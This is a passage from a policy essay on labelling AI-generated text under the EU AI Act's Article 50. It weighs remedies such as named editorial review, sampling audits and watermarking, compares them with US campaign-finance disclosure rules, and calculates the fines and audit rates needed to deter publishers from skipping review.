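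Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that platforms will rarely have to label such text under Article 50(4). That is a gap, but a label would do little to close it, because a user who asks Grok for an explanation normally knows that software wrote the answer. The user can't see the instruction that slanted the answer, and a notice reading "AI" would not reveal it.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to stop arguments about topic is to label all published AI-generated text unless a named editor has reviewed it and accepts responsibility. The supplement company would then gain nothing by calling its article on joint pain a product description. Like any universal labeling rule, this one would produce many labels that give readers little information. Lawmakers could exempt fiction and short routine notices, but publishers would then argue about what counts as routine.

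Naming a person matters because the AI Act lets a company hold editorial responsibility. An editor whose name appears beside an article has more reason to read it. A dishonest publisher could still pay someone to lend a name to hundreds of texts a day, so a record of the person's review is needed too. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* says organisations will need documented editorial workflows with named responsibility.

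A useful record would show who reviewed the text, how long they spent on it, which sources they checked and what they changed. Someone who approved 600 articles in one day would be easy to spot. But software can invent notes and timings, and the paperwork would take time away from reporting at small newspapers. Records may also identify confidential sources. A government should not be able to find out who leaked the loan in the playing field case by asking for proof that the newspaper checked its AI-written draft.

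Sampling audits reduce these problems, because the publisher has to produce full records for only a few texts and can black out the names of sources. An independent authority should choose the publishers and texts at random, because officials might otherwise audit the newspapers that criticise them most. The Cypriot project suggests that a small team can check a great deal, although looking for candidates' names is much easier than judging whether an editor really read a text.

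A trigger based on reach would cover the activist with 300,000 followers. Publishers have to know before posting whether the duty applies, so the rule should use past reach, such as 50,000 readers in the previous month. People could avoid the duty by splitting their audience between several accounts, much as the anonymous advertisers in Cyprus replaced their accounts. The rule would also bring private individuals under a law written mainly for organisations. A trigger based on who publishes the text is easier to check. Lawmakers could require a label on any unreviewed AI text from a party, candidate or public body, whatever its subject, but this would miss proxies.

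Machine-readable marking helps when a publisher is abroad or doesn't disclose that it uses AI. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from newer Claude models worldwide. But a screenshot or a change of format can be enough to make text untraceable, and a hostile government can avoid marking by running a modified open model on its own computers. Even with a perfect watermark, an authority could not tell whether an editor had reviewed the text. The watermark could only help it choose which texts to audit, and some of those would belong to honest publishers who reviewed everything.

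Advance rulings would help publishers who are unsure rather than dishonest. A small listed company could ask whether its AI-written quarterly sales report needs a label and rely on the answer. An authority should answer questions about types of text and publish the answers, because approving individual articles before publication would be too close to censorship. Rulings take staff time. They protect publishers only if the authority can't withdraw them retroactively.

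### Magic words and fixed dates

American campaign finance law shows that a bright line can make avoidance easier. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court considered limits and disclosure duties for election spending by people outside the campaigns. Because the statute's wording was vague, the Court read it to cover only messages that expressly advocated a candidate's election or defeat. A footnote gave examples such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject", which lawyers came to call the magic words.

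Advertisers could quickly tell whether an ad fell under the magic words test, and could easily avoid it. In 1996 a television ad in Montana accused a candidate for Congress of hitting his wife, then told viewers to call and tell him to support family values. It contained no magic words, so it counted as an ad about an issue. The Supreme Court conceded in *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003) that the test had become "functionally meaningless", partly because advertisers seldom wanted to use such words anyway.

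Congress had replaced the test for many broadcast ads in 2002. Under the new rule, an "electioneering communication" was a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that:

- referred to a clearly identified candidate for federal office
- ran within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary
- could reach at least 50,000 people in the relevant district or state, if the candidate was running for Congress

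The 2002 rule would have covered the Montana ad if it ran close enough to the vote. An advertiser could no longer avoid the rule by choosing different verbs, and leaving out the candidate's name or waiting until after the election would have defeated the ad's purpose. The magic words were also a bright line, but the main advantage of the 2002 rule was that avoiding it usually meant giving up something the advertiser wanted.

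Advertisers could still avoid the rule by running an ad 61 days before the election or by placing it on the internet, which the definition left out and where much political advertising later moved. The rule also covered some genuine issue ads that named a candidate. In *Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the government could not apply the law's ban on corporate and union funding to an ad that could reasonably be read as anything other than an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. This test required judges to interpret ads' messages again when they applied the ban.

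*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) struck down the ban on corporate election ads but upheld the disclosure duty. Under a 2007 regulation, however, companies and unions had to name only donors who gave for the purpose of furthering such ads. A donor who gave to a group's general funds could stay anonymous, so viewers might learn which group had paid for an ad but not who had paid the group.

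An AI labelling law that listed words such as "council", "vote" or "vaccine" would repeat the mistake of the magic words and fail faster, because a language model can rewrite a thousand articles without those words in minutes. A better trigger is whether a human has reviewed the text. A publisher can then avoid the label by actually reviewing it, which costs money but gives readers much of the protection they need. As with the donors, the wording of the duty matters as much as the trigger. If "review" could mean clicking a button, the publisher could avoid the label without giving readers any protection.

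### When cheating pays

Suppose a publisher puts out 38,000 AI-written texts a year on matters of public interest. A proper review takes half an hour and costs €12.50, so reviewing them all would cost €475,000 a year. Instead, an employee approves each text without reading it, and the publisher leaves off the AI labels.

If an authority has a 2% chance of discovering this in a given year, the publisher's expected fine is 2% of whatever the authority would impose. A publisher that cares only about money will cheat unless the expected fine exceeds €475,000, so the fine itself would have to be above €23.75 million (€475,000 divided by 0.02).

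The AI Act's limits allow such a fine only for companies with an annual turnover above about €792 million. Deterring companies with lower turnover would require a higher chance of detection.

| Publisher's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter, at the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small or medium-sized) | €300,000 | None is high enough |
| €40 million (small or medium-sized) | €1.2 million | About 40% |
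| €300 million | €15 million | About 3.2% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | About 1.6% |

The smallest publisher would come out €175,000 ahead by skipping the review, even if the authority caught it and imposed the maximum fine every year. The lower cap on fines protects small companies from ruin, which is reasonable, but it also means fines alone can't make them do an expensive review.

The publisher can always skip the review lawfully by adding a label, so cheating saves it only the cost of the review or the cost of the label, whichever is lower. If labels would lose it €50,000 a year in subscriptions, a fine above €2.5 million would deter cheating at a 2% chance of detection. The publisher with €10 million in turnover could not be made to pay that much, but the gap is small enough for audits to close.

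Suppose the authority audits one publisher in five each year and asks each for the review records of 30 random texts. A publisher that reviewed nothing would have about a 20% chance of being caught each year, and any fine above €250,000 would deter it. If a publisher skipped a tenth of its reviews, an audit would have a 96% chance of including at least one unreviewed text. These figures assume that auditors can recognise a fake review, so the quality of the records matters as much as the number of audits.

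Real publishers also fear embarrassment and libel suits, and many would obey the law without any threat. But authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and Article 50 sets no frequency for inspections. Both the fine and the chance of detection depend on having an authority to enforce the rule. Hungary had no working authority for Regulation 2024/900 during its 2026 campaign. When a media policy group asked the justice ministry which body would be responsible and what the penalties would be, the ministry replied that it "does not process data" on this.
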